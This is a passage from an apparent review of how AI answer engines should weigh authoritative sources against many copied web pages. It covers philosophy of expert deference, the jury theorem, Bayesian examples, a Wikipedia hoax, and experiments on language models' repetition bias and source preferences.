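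A model can easily count how many other experts agree, but their agreement adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently.

Third-party assessments include degrees, professional licences and ratings. A model with a search tool can check many of them, for instance by looking up a doctor in the medical council's register or a paper in a list of retractions. This means leaving the page, as the professional fact-checkers did when they judged the two groups of paediatricians. But any group can call itself an academy and issue certificates, so the model must also check whether the certifying body is trustworthy. In a specialised field, that takes some of the expertise the layperson lacks.

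Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to fund work on their more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but it is large enough that funding is worth checking. People do seem to take funding into account. *Under the Influence* (2026), which examines how AI agents handle attempts to influence them, cites research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning it was privately funded.

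In Pradhan and Goley's experiment, disclosing an analyst's conflict of interest shifted the models' reliance on the analyst by an average of only 0.018, compared with 0.445 for adding a sensible method and statistics. But the disclosures were indirect. In one, the analyst mentioned having built the forecasting model "when I sourced them", meaning when the analyst brought the company to the firm as a possible investment. Many human readers would miss that, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would treat a plain statement that a drug company paid for a study. Sponsors can also hide their involvement, as the public relations firm behind minimumwage.com did. Goldman thinks that a bias shared by a whole field is even harder for an outsider to detect.

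Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Laypeople can eventually check many claims that only experts could assess when they were made. In 2000, for example, only specialists could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. A layperson who has repeatedly seen astronomers get such predictions right can infer that they have special knowledge.

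Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to research a witness's record. An assistant that answers within seconds has a similar problem, but its developers could compile records in advance, such as how often a statistics office has had to revise its figures. Such records would work well for weather forecasts but poorly for a historian's account of why a medieval king went to war, which nobody can check in the same way.

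### Does deferring reduce errors?

A model that finds the right authority still has to decide how far to follow it. Jennifer Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's argument for complete deference. Suppose I am wrong more often than an authority is, and I give its view extra weight but sometimes overrule it. I make mistakes at its rate when I follow it and at my own higher rate when I overrule it, so I would do better to follow it every time.

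In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, the source is right on 90, the assistant alone would be right on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they disagree on 34 questions, and the source is right on 27 of those. If the assistant always follows the source, it gets 90 right. If it overrules the source in a random half of the disagreements, it gets about 80.

Lackey replies that some policies are better than always following an authority, such as following it except when what it says is highly doubtful. If the assistant overrules the source on only five questions, where it has strong evidence of a mistake, and is right about four of them, it now gets 93 right. On yes-or-no questions, overruling the source helps whenever the assistant is right more than half the time it does so. An approval letter that contradicts the register is a good reason to doubt the register's date,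 but a vague memory from training is not. The experiments with biology results and impossible statistics suggest that models can't yet reliably tell strong reasons from weak ones, so they should rarely overrule a competent source.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Raz's argument inspired the best-known philosophical defence of deference, by Linda Zagzebski. In *Epistemic Authority*, she argues that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim in question. Philosophers call this pre-emption. For example, a driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing the risk of a fine against being late. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), Zagzebski explains that the replaced reasons can still support other beliefs, and that pre-emption covers only questions on which one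 judges the authority more likely to be right. An assistant that treated the regulator's register this way would give 12 March as the approval date and set the ten articles aside.

Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats had to predict whether a light would be green or red. If green comes up 75% of the time, people tend to guess green 75% of the time and so are right in about 62.5% of cases. The rats always choose green and are right in 75%. Lackey points out that people could match the rats without pre-emption, by giving the better source so much weight that it always wins.

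Lackey treats an expert as an adviser whose word is evidence to be weighed with everything else, as a jury weighs an expert witness's testimony. Zagzebski accepts that a patient may stop regarding a doctor as an authority if the doctor tells them to take 4,000 pills an hour. But the patient can see that the advice is absurd only by comparing it with other things they know, and Lackey says that this is just weighing. Complete deference, or pre-emption, also offers no obvious way to choose between two authorities who disagree. And someone who has deferred completely for years has little other evidence to turn to if the authority is discredited.

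Grundmann defends a narrower version of pre-emption, in which an expert's judgement displaces only the layperson's own evidence from within the subject. Evidence from outside it, such as signs that somebody has hacked the register, could still count. He also warns that a true claim can seem absurd, so a layperson who rejected whatever sounded wrong would reject some truths. For example, if someone adds 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, it will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, but most people guess that the gap would be close to zero.

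Another objection to pre-emption, from *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), is that it gives especially awkward results when the layperson and the authority already agree. It does seem wasteful to discard good evidence because an expert has reached the same conclusion. Lackey's later *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises an objection about experts who abuse the trust placed in them, and applies it to both the original and the modified versions of pre-emption.

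The two sides would usually give the same answer, since Lackey allows an expert's word to weigh so heavily that it practically guarantees agreement with the expert. They differ when there is specific evidence that an authority has made a mistake, or when authorities conflict. Answer engines regularly meet both situations, and weighing handles them better. But an assistant that weighs badly could let ten copied articles outweigh a correct register. The assistant should therefore start by giving the register much more weight on approval dates, and drop that advantage only for evidence as specific as a contradictory approval letter.

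Lackey describes another problem with repeating an authority without knowing its reasons. Matilda, a cancer specialist, relies on a competent colleague's word when she tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, and Matilda arguably knows that it is, but she hasn't seen the test results and can't answer the patient's questions about it. Similarly, an assistant that repeats the register's date only because the register is on a list of trusted sites will have nothing useful to say if the user asks why every news story gives 15 March.

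## When agreement among many web pages is evidence

The ten articles that give 15 March as the drug's approval date could be strong evidence that the register's date of 12 March is wrong, or no better evidence than a single article. That depends on how each article got its date, and probability theory gives a way to work out the difference.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when an odd number of sources each give one of two possible answers, only one of which is correct. It assumes that every source is equally likely to be right and that the sources are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. If each source's chance of being right is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than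 any single source, and it gets closer to certainty as more sources join. Adding sources makes the majority less likely to be right if that chance is below one half.

If eleven independent sources are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly k of them are right is C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources out of eleven. The majority is right when k is at least six. The chances are 22.1% for six, 23.6% for seven, 17.7% for eight, 8.9% for nine, 2.7% for ten and 0.4% for eleven, which add up to about 75%. With 101 such sources, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

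If each source is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven sources is right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Web pages could well be this unreliable on a question with a popular wrong answer, such as whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon.

The theorem also requires a source to be equally trustworthy whichever answer it gives, as Lahno (2014) points out in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*. A forecaster, for example, must be right as often when predicting a thunderstorm as when predicting none. Many competent sources don't meet this condition. Suppose ten hospitals check whether a new drug damages the liver. If it does, each hospital has a 30% chance of detecting the damage, and if it doesn't, each has a 1% chance of reporting damage by mistake. Three hospitals report damage and seven report none. Although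 most of the hospitals found no damage, this result is more than 2,000 times as likely if the drug damages the liver as if it doesn't.

### What copying does to a majority

If ten of the eleven pages copied the other one, the majority is right exactly as often as that page, which is 60% of the time instead of 75%. It doesn't take that much copying to lose the whole benefit. Once six of the eleven pages share one origin, they form a majority by themselves, and the other five can't change the result. (When each source is right only 40% of the time, copying actually helps, because one bad source is right more often than a majority of eleven.)

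Complete agreement can be a sign of copying. Eleven independent sources that are each right 60% of the time would all give the same answer only about once in 270 questions, so when eleven pages of that quality agree, a shared origin is often a better explanation than each page being right independently.

Sources can also share an error without copying one another. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chick's sex from its strut, and one person, Dawn, who goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a bird is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should be equally confident in either answer, because the millions are repeating the result of one method. In the same way, ten reporters who have never met could each take the same mistyped date from a drug company's press release.

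Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's assumptions of independence and competence are in fundamental tension. In the press release example, the ten reporters aren't independent, since an error in the release misleads them all. One could restore independence by taking the release as given and asking only whether each reporter copies it correctly. But if the release is wrong, every careful reporter will probably be wrong too, so the competence assumption, that each is right more than half the time, no longer holds.

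### The register against ten articles

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how many articles it takes to outweigh the register. In its odds form, the rule multiplies the initial odds between two possibilities by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is under one possibility than under the other.

Suppose the regulator approved the drug on either 12 or 15 March, and both dates are equally likely at first. The register is 20 times as likely to show 12 March if that is the true date as it is if the true date is 15 March. Each article is twice as likely to give 15 March if that is the true date as it is if the true date is 12 March. These invented figures reflect the view that the register is a good source and each article a weak one.

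If the articles are independent, their ratios multiply, and ten of them favour 15 March by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. The register favours 12 March by 20 to 1, so the combined odds are 1,024 to 20, or about 51 to 1, for 15 March. If all ten articles copied one news agency, they count as one, and the combined odds are 20 to 2, or 10 to 1, for 12 March.

| Independent origins behind the ten articles | Odds of 12 March against 15 March | Probability of 12 March |
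|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 20 to 8 | 71% |
| 4 | 20 to 16 | 56% |
| 5 | 20 to 32 | 38% |
| 10 | 20 to 1,024 | 2% |

Five independent articles are enough to outweigh the register, since 2^5 is 32 and the register favours its date 20 to 1. Four are too few, since 2^4 is only 16. The number of articles needed rises slowly as the register becomes more reliable. If it favoured its date 100 to 1, seven independent articles would outweigh it.

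An assistant rarely knows how many origins the articles have, and even a small chance of copying greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. Suppose an independent article has an 80% chance of giving 15 March if that date is right and a 40% chance if it is wrong, which keeps the ratio at 2 to 1. Suppose also a 90% chance that the ten articles are independent and a 10% chance that they all copied one origin. If 15 March is right, the chance that all ten give it is 0.9 × 0.8^10 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 17.7%. If 12 March is right, the chance is 0.9 × 0.4^10 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 4.0%. Together, the articles favour 15 March by only 4.4 to 1, so the register still outweighs them.

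This is because ten independent articles would hardly ever agree on a wrong date, while ten copies of a wrong article always would. On these figures, an assistant would need to be more than 98.5% sure that the articles were independent before preferring their date. Real cases usually fall between complete independence and complete copying, which would change the exact threshold. But an assistant that treats pages as independent because it has seen no sign of copying will be far too confident.

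### The effective number of sources

Statisticians who interview several people in each household have a similar problem, since members of a household tend to give similar answers. They use a simple formula to estimate how many independent interviews the sample is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of sources and r is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. Ten articles count as ten independent sources when r is 0, about 3.6 when r is 0.2, and one when r is 1. Even a thousand articles count as just under five when r is 0.2. The count can never exceed 1/r, so fetching more pages soon becomes pointless if they tend to share their errors.

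As a rough guide, the 3.6 effective articles in the drug example favour 15 March by about 12 to 1, which is weaker than the register's 20 to 1 against that date. If r falls to 0.1, there are 5.3 effective articles, which favour 15 March by about 38 to 1 and outweigh the register. The two are equal when r is about 0.15, and nobody could estimate r from ten web pages precisely enough to know whether it was above or below that value.

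The formula also treats every source as equally reliable, and it was designed for averages, so using it in Bayes' rule is only an approximation. Using it also requires the correlation between sources' errors, which is harder to measure than how often the sources agree. Barnett points out that two people who are each right five times out of six must reach the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Reliable sources therefore often agree without copying, and an assistant that treated all agreement as a sign of copying would discount the most reliable sources most.

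Another problem is that copying on the web tends to come in clusters. Suppose seven of the ten articles copied one agency, two copied another, and the last reporter telephoned the drug company. The formula gives an effective number of 1.85, because the seven copies dominate the average. Someone who traced each article to its origin would find three origins and could count each once. Tracing therefore gives a better answer than the formula when it is possible. Software can help by looking for copied wording, but it can miss a reporter who copies the date from an agency story and rewrites the rest.

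### Do uncritical followers add anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether agreement that comes from copying is worthless as evidence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them.

Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, X the event that the guru believes it, and Y the event that a follower does. Together, the two beliefs support H by

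[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)]

The left-hand fraction is the support from the guru alone. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether or not H is true, so the right-hand fraction is 1 divided by 1 and the follower adds nothing. A less loyal follower who copies the guru 80% of the time, regardless of the truth, also adds nothing, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

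A follower's agreement does add evidence if the follower is more likely to agree when the claim is true. This can happen because the follower has separate evidence or would notice if the guru's reasons were bad. Suppose a newspaper checks agency reports before printing them, never changes a correct date, and catches half of the wrong ones. It is twice as likely to repeat a correct date as a wrong one, so its agreement doubles the odds that the date is correct, as much as a fully independent article does in the drug example.

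Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle and defends going by the numbers in some cases. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecaster. If many sensible people believe a forecast because they know the forecaster's record, their agreement is a reason to trust the forecast, even though none of them has looked at the weather data. They may be poor at predicting the weather but good at choosing whom to believe, which Coady calls meta-expertise.

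In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) finds this persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for their belief that humans are warming the planet, they would be well placed to judge whether those colleagues are competent. Their agreement would therefore give a layperson good reason to believe it.

Goldman's formula can accommodate this case. A listener who isn't sure whether the forecaster is good should expect sensible people to follow a good forecaster more often than a bad one. Since a good forecaster's predictions are more often true, the followers are more likely to agree with a true prediction than with a false one, so the right-hand fraction is above 1. Coady is right that people who choose their source carefully can add evidence, but from the listener's point of view they aren't non-discriminating.

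Lackey goes further and argues that no good definition of dependence supports the rule that dependent opinions add nothing. In Barnett's account of her argument, three students take a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, Beth gives another, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad first checked Beth's work or judged her reliable, his agreement adds something. If he copied blindly, it adds nothing, but Lackey blames this on his irrationality, which means he is no longer the others' intellectual equal.

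Barnett replies that the people who judge chicks by their strut are all rational and equally reliable, yet a million of them agreeing is no better evidence than one person's judgment. He proposes asking whether someone could have predicted the agreement. If Chad might have corrected Beth's answer or decided not to trust her, his agreement is informative. If everyone already knew that Chad trusted Beth and would copy her, his agreement adds nothing to the evidence his trust already gave them.

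Barnett's test works well for web pages. A website that automatically republishes everything from a news agency would print the agency's date whether or not it was right, so its copy adds no evidence. A medical journal that reviews thirty trials and cites one could have chosen differently, so its choice is some evidence that the trial is sound. Most copied articles on the web are probably more like the automatic copies, since a reporter with an hour to write a story has little time to check a date.

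The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a person could assume experts are independent until there is evidence they aren't. This seems reasonable for witnesses who have never met, but copying is so common on the web that an assistant should start from the opposite assumption.

Careful people can also produce worthless agreement when they act one after another, which economists call an information cascade. Suppose two diners choose the restaurant on the left because their guidebooks recommend it. A third diner's guidebook recommends the one on the right, but the diner sees two people on the left and reasonably joins them. Everyone who comes later does the same, and a hundred people fill the restaurant because of two guidebooks. A popular claim can spread across websites in the same way, even if each writer considers whether to believe it.

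### A hoax that Wikipedia and the press confirmed for each other

In circular reporting, several sources appear to confirm a claim but all draw on one original source. Sometimes the original source cites its copies as proof. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* describes a case that lasted ten years.

On 6 February 2012, a university lecturer warned a class not to rely on Wikipedia, and mentioned that a friend of the lecturer's had named himself on the site as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex then edited the article to say that Alan MacMasters, a friend sitting next to him, had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. The Daily Mirror soon included MacMasters's toaster in a list of great British inventions. A year later, Alex created a Wikipedia article about MacMasters and illustrated it with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian.

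More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor of the toaster, and the Scottish government's Brand Scotland website listed it among the country's achievements. In 2018 the Bank of England put MacMasters on a longlist of candidates for the £50 note, but removed him after further checks. Meanwhile, Alex kept adding to the story, claiming for instance that MacMasters had helped develop lighting for the London Underground. When news outlets repeated these false claims, he cited their reports in the Wikipedia article.

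In 2021, newspapers, books, a government website and an encyclopedia article with references all agreed on who invented the toaster. Together they were no better evidence than one anonymous edit by a student who told the BBC he had no idea who invented it. Preferring reputable publishers or official websites wouldn't have helped much. Several of the copies came from reputable publishers, and the government website belonged to a body that promotes Scotland and has no special knowledge of the history of toasters.

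Checking dates would have worked better. A man who invented the toaster in 1893 should appear in a patent or a newspaper from the time, but everything about MacMasters dated from after February 2012. Museum curators and toaster collectors told the BBC that the first patent for a commercially successful toaster came from Frank Shailor of General Electric in 1909. In the end, a 15-year-old called Adam thought the photograph looked edited and said so on an internet forum in July 2022. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within a day of learning about his post.

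Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied hoax articles from across Wikipedia's history and found that editors catch most of them quickly, but a small number survive for a long time and collect many citations across the web. These surviving hoaxes are the most dangerous for an answer engine because they already look well confirmed when it retrieves them.

### When a crowd knows better than an office

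Many people can be a better source than an official one when they have seen something that the official source didn't see or doesn't want to report. A bus company's timetable is the best source on when the 8:15 should leave, but the passengers at the stop know whether it came. Suppose the company's statement that the bus ran last Tuesday favours that claim 20 to 1, while each passenger's complaint favours the opposite 5 to 1. Two independent complaints together favour the opposite 25 to 1, which outweighs the company's statement. Complaints from passengers at different stops would be stronger evidence than complaints from two friends who may have waited together at the wrong stop.

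Even rumours can be accurate in the right conditions. Alexandra cites research, going back to the 1940s, which found that workplace rumours tend to be true and become more accurate as they spread. Employees who hear that a factory will close have a strong reason to check. Several may know something relevant, such as whether the firm has ordered next year's materials, and in a small, stable group people learn whose stories to trust. A false rumour is therefore likely to reach someone who can contradict it, perhaps while management is still denying that it has any plans.

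Coady thinks that this holds more widely. People usually hesitate to pass on a story they find implausible, so each person who repeats a rumour filters it a little, and in general a rumour becomes more believable the further it spreads. Alexandra disagrees, because what people find plausible depends on what they already believe. In medieval Europe, the false story that Jews murdered Christian children spread widely among people who already hated Jews, and everyone who repeated it judged it by the same prejudice. This objection is a good one for the web, where people who repeat a story often can't check it and lose little if it turns out to be false.

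An assistant should therefore give more weight to agreement among people who each had their own chance to notice if the claim was wrong. The volunteers who made their own list of an army's dead had that chance with every name. So do hundreds of customers who each report that a phone overheats, if they are real customers. Hardly anyone outside the regulator and the drug company has that chance with a drug's approval date, so ten articles about it usually trace back to only one or two sources.

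## Whether language models respond to source quality or to repetition

An assistant that retrieves the register and ten copied articles needs to recognise that the register is the better source for an approval date and that the ten articles count as one source. Experiments show that language models respond to who makes a claim, but many respond more strongly to how often the claim appears in their input, even when the same source makes it every time.

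Early research on conflicting evidence mostly ignored where it came from. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), for example, studied how the relevance and style of evidence affect models' answers, but not how its source does. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source directly.

### Invented facts from invented sources

A model that learned the true answer in training, or learned to favour a particular newspaper, may give little weight to the evidence in its prompt. Schuster and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time, such as a person's date of birth, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions, with both versions in each pair equally plausible.

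They also created four kinds of sources: government agencies such as a town's civil registry, local newspapers, ordinary people, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

Each model read two tables with conflicting descriptions and answered a question about the disputed detail by choosing A or B. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. They asked every question twice, with the tables in opposite orders, because models often favour an answer for its position. They then calculated

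source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)

Suppose a model sees two tables, one giving a person's birth year as 1962 and the other as 1971. When neither table names a source, the model gives 1962 a probability of 48%. If the probability rises to 60% when 1962 comes from a civil registry and 1971 from a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 12 points. Subtracting the original 48% removes any bias toward 1962 that was present without the sources.

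All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source, of any kind, to one marked as having no source. Eleven ranked government and newspapers above ordinary people and social media users, and the combined ranking put the four in that order. The models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, although a large following is poor evidence that someone knows a fact such as a building's opening date.

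This order works for a date of birth recorded in a civil registry, but not for every claim. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

Asking a model which sources it trusts isn't a reliable way to learn its preferences. In one study, researchers asked models which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with how the same models had resolved conflicts between sources. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction but stronger. In 38, a significant preference reversed when the model was asked about it.

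### Separating a majority from repetition

Schuster and colleagues next tested whether more support for the weaker source could overturn these preferences. They set a claim from a government agency, the most preferred kind of source, against one from social media, the least preferred. The agency's table always appeared once, while the social media claim appeared in three arrangements.

| Arrangement of the social media claim | Sources for it | Times it appears | Average shift in preference |
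|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 2 | 2 | 33.90 points |
| One table credited to two users | 2 | 1 | 6.17 points |
| Two identical tables from one user | 1 | 2 | 30.04 points |

The shift is the change in the preference measure compared with showing one table from each side. When two users each had their own table, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. The models don't seem to have been just following the majority, because they kept their preference for the government when one table named both users, which left the majority the same. Every model also preferred the repeated claim when a single user's table appeared twice, although there was no majority.

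Repetition alone therefore produced a shift almost 90% as large as repetition and a majority together. This is repetition bias, a model's tendency to favour a claim because it appears more than once in its input. It resembles the illusory truth effect in people, who rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

The 6-point shift for a second user is easier to defend, because that user may have checked the fact separately, whereas a second copy of the same user's table adds no evidence.

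Repetition bias was even stronger when neither claim had a source, so naming sources gave some protection. That protection was weak, because models mostly chose a repeated claim without a source over a claim with one.

### Instructions and training against repetition bias

The researchers instructed the model to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the bias toward repeated information, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order of sources.

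Training worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and answered each question with both tables shown once. The other copy, the student, answered the same question with both tables shown once and also with one table repeated. Training reduced the following quantity:

0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

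D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The larger term penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice, and the smaller term for losing the teacher's source preferences.

The researchers trained the student with newspapers and ordinary people as sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users, which were not in its training. They also instructed it to consider credibility. When a government claim competed with an unsourced claim, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, which is 72.5% of its original size. When a government claim competed with one from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to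 9.1.

The method copies the teacher's source preferences, good or bad. It may also teach a model to ignore useful evidence. After training, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users named on one table, even though the users with separate tables might both have checked the fact.

The experiment differs from a working answer engine in several ways. The models had to choose a letter without reasoning step by step or writing an answer. Forced choice doesn't explain the whole result, since 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources in the same order when they could also reply that the question had no answer. The models are also older and much smaller than those in leading assistants in late 2026. The conflicting claims were equally plausible, while in practice a model's training may lead it to reject a conspiracy theory about the moon landing however often it appears. The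 repeated tables were exact copies, which simple software could have deleted, but copies on the web often differ in wording.

### Familiar names and labels

Assistants also encounter real publishers, and their training text contains a lot about them. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same meaning, labelled them with different news outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. It also ran similar tests with academic journals and online shops. Many models had strong preferences that the content could not explain, and these were usually stronger in larger models.

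The preferences partly matched each source's field. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time on health, but only 19% of the time on computer vision. They chose the electronics shop Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is better than a fixed ranking because it takes some account of each source's likely expertise.

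However, a model's preference for a source can weaken just because the source appears under a different name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could exploit models' reliance on familiar names.

They also gave the models three articles on each of 3,855 news events, from outlets of different political leanings. Swapping the outlets' labels noticeably changed which articles the models selected, and instructing them not to favour any source made little difference. Instructions worked better when they specified what to look for. GPT-4.1 Nano's rate of choosing the cheapest offer among Amazon sellers rose from 48.4% to 70% when it was asked to prioritise price.

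Newer models that reason and search have source preferences too. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, as they searched the web for products, accommodation and academic papers. It compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position. All 12 models favoured products from Walmart, for instance, but only two favoured those from Target, another general retailer.

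They then looked at cases in which one item met one fewer requirement than another and the model selected only one of the two. The model chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median when that item came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site the model tended to avoid. The figure was 2% when the worse item came from the avoided site, and 19% when the model neither favoured nor avoided either site.

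The sites' names caused at least part of this. When the researchers swapped the site names on two equally suitable items, GPT-5.6 Luna selected a product 27.0 percentage points more often under the preferred site's name, and a paper 14.1 points more often. These results show that a source's name can outweigh other evidence available to the model. They don't show how often a model would accept a wrong date from a preferred publisher, because the task was to choose among items, not to resolve factual disputes.

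Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products and attached the name of an invented shop to the better product in 80% of the examples. When both products were equally good, the models then chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time, up from about 50% before training. A model could similarly learn that regulators' websites are usually right, and then trust a register entry that contains a typing error.

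### Memory, the user and the document

A document may give one date, the user may give another, and the model may have learned a third in training. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families weigh these three sources. The models first answered multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge and mathematics on their own, then answered them again after reading a right or wrong statement attributed to the user, to a document, or to both.

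In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, the document influenced the answer more than the user did. Instruction training and other later stages of development strengthened this tendency, lowering the ratio of the user's influence to the document's from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama family. The Qwen3 models also relied more on documents when they reasoned before answering, with a ratio of 0.80 rather than 0.89.

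The difference between user and document almost disappeared when the statements used natural wording that fitted the question. The ratio then averaged 0.97 on everyday knowledge and 0.99 on mathematics. Fluent, relevant wording seems to reduce the effect of a text's source on models.

Most models were also bad at telling good information from bad. When a model was wrong and the user or document gave the right answer, the model accepted the correction 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the questions. But when the model was right and the user or document was wrong, the model kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Between 66.7% and 96.3% of the models were what Li and colleagues call impressionable, meaning that they accepted at least half of the correct statements but resisted fewer than half of the wrong ones.

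Training Qwen3 8B on a mixture of right, wrong and conflicting statements raised its accuracy from 10.7% to 51.7% when it read only wrong statements, but lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6% when it read correct ones. The training therefore made the model harder to mislead but also somewhat harder to correct. The statements were short and artificial, so a retrieved page that includes reasoning might have a different effect.

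### Repetition in newer models

Repetition still misleads some models released in 2026. The best models can discount it almost perfectly when they know how the reports are related, but web pages seldom include this information.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models as judges of news claims. The paper found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet, so copied reports are a normal part of what an answer engine retrieves. The models were then given 80 false claims about invented people, which they could judge only from reports attributed to invented outlets. The table shows how many false claims each model accepted.

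| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Adding copies didn't always raise their acceptance rates. With ten copies, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one appearance, so repetition could make little difference.

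For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, the rise from 64% to 76% with exact copies could be due to chance. When it could also answer that it was unsure, it accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and all of them after three differently worded reports. Changing the wording could therefore make copied claims more convincing to a stronger model. The note made Gemini 2.5 Pro too skeptical, and it rejected even true claims about the invented people, although reports that share one source can still be true.

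*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) also found large differences between models in a simulated social media feed. Repetition made Gemma 3 4B rate statements as more truthful. It didn't raise truth ratings from GPT-5 nano, which was mildly sceptical of repeated content.

A model may correctly identify two reports as coming from the same study and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers. In one case, GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, received the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, then a later paper from the same trial and a paper from a different trial. When asked which of the two later papers was independent of the main report, it answered correctly ten times out of ten. But in five separate requests to weigh the evidence,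 it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent confirmation every time.

The same thing happened with an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. In two further cases, GPT-5.5 made the error four times out of five, but it stopped when instructed to group papers by trial, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. Five medical topics are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but they show that an assistant can pass a test on whether sources are independent and then fail to use that knowledge in its answer.

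Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, checked models' probability calculations on problems with a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that each issued three reports. Every report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated exactly how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, so Bayes' rule gave one correct probability for each problem.

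A single report gives odds of 0.65 to 0.35, or about 1.9 to 1. Three agreeing reports from a source give odds of about 6.4 to 1 if they are independent, but only 1.9 to 1 if they are copies. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, they count as 1.702 independent reports. With both models set to low reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them as 1.700 independent reports and GPT-6.1 Sol as 1.702.

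Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model with reasoning switched off, counted three perfect copies of a report as about 2.9 separate reports, which gives odds of roughly 6.1 to 1 instead of the correct 1.9 to 1. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, stayed too close to its starting probability. The models differ in several ways besides reasoning, so the experiment can't show that reasoning made the difference.

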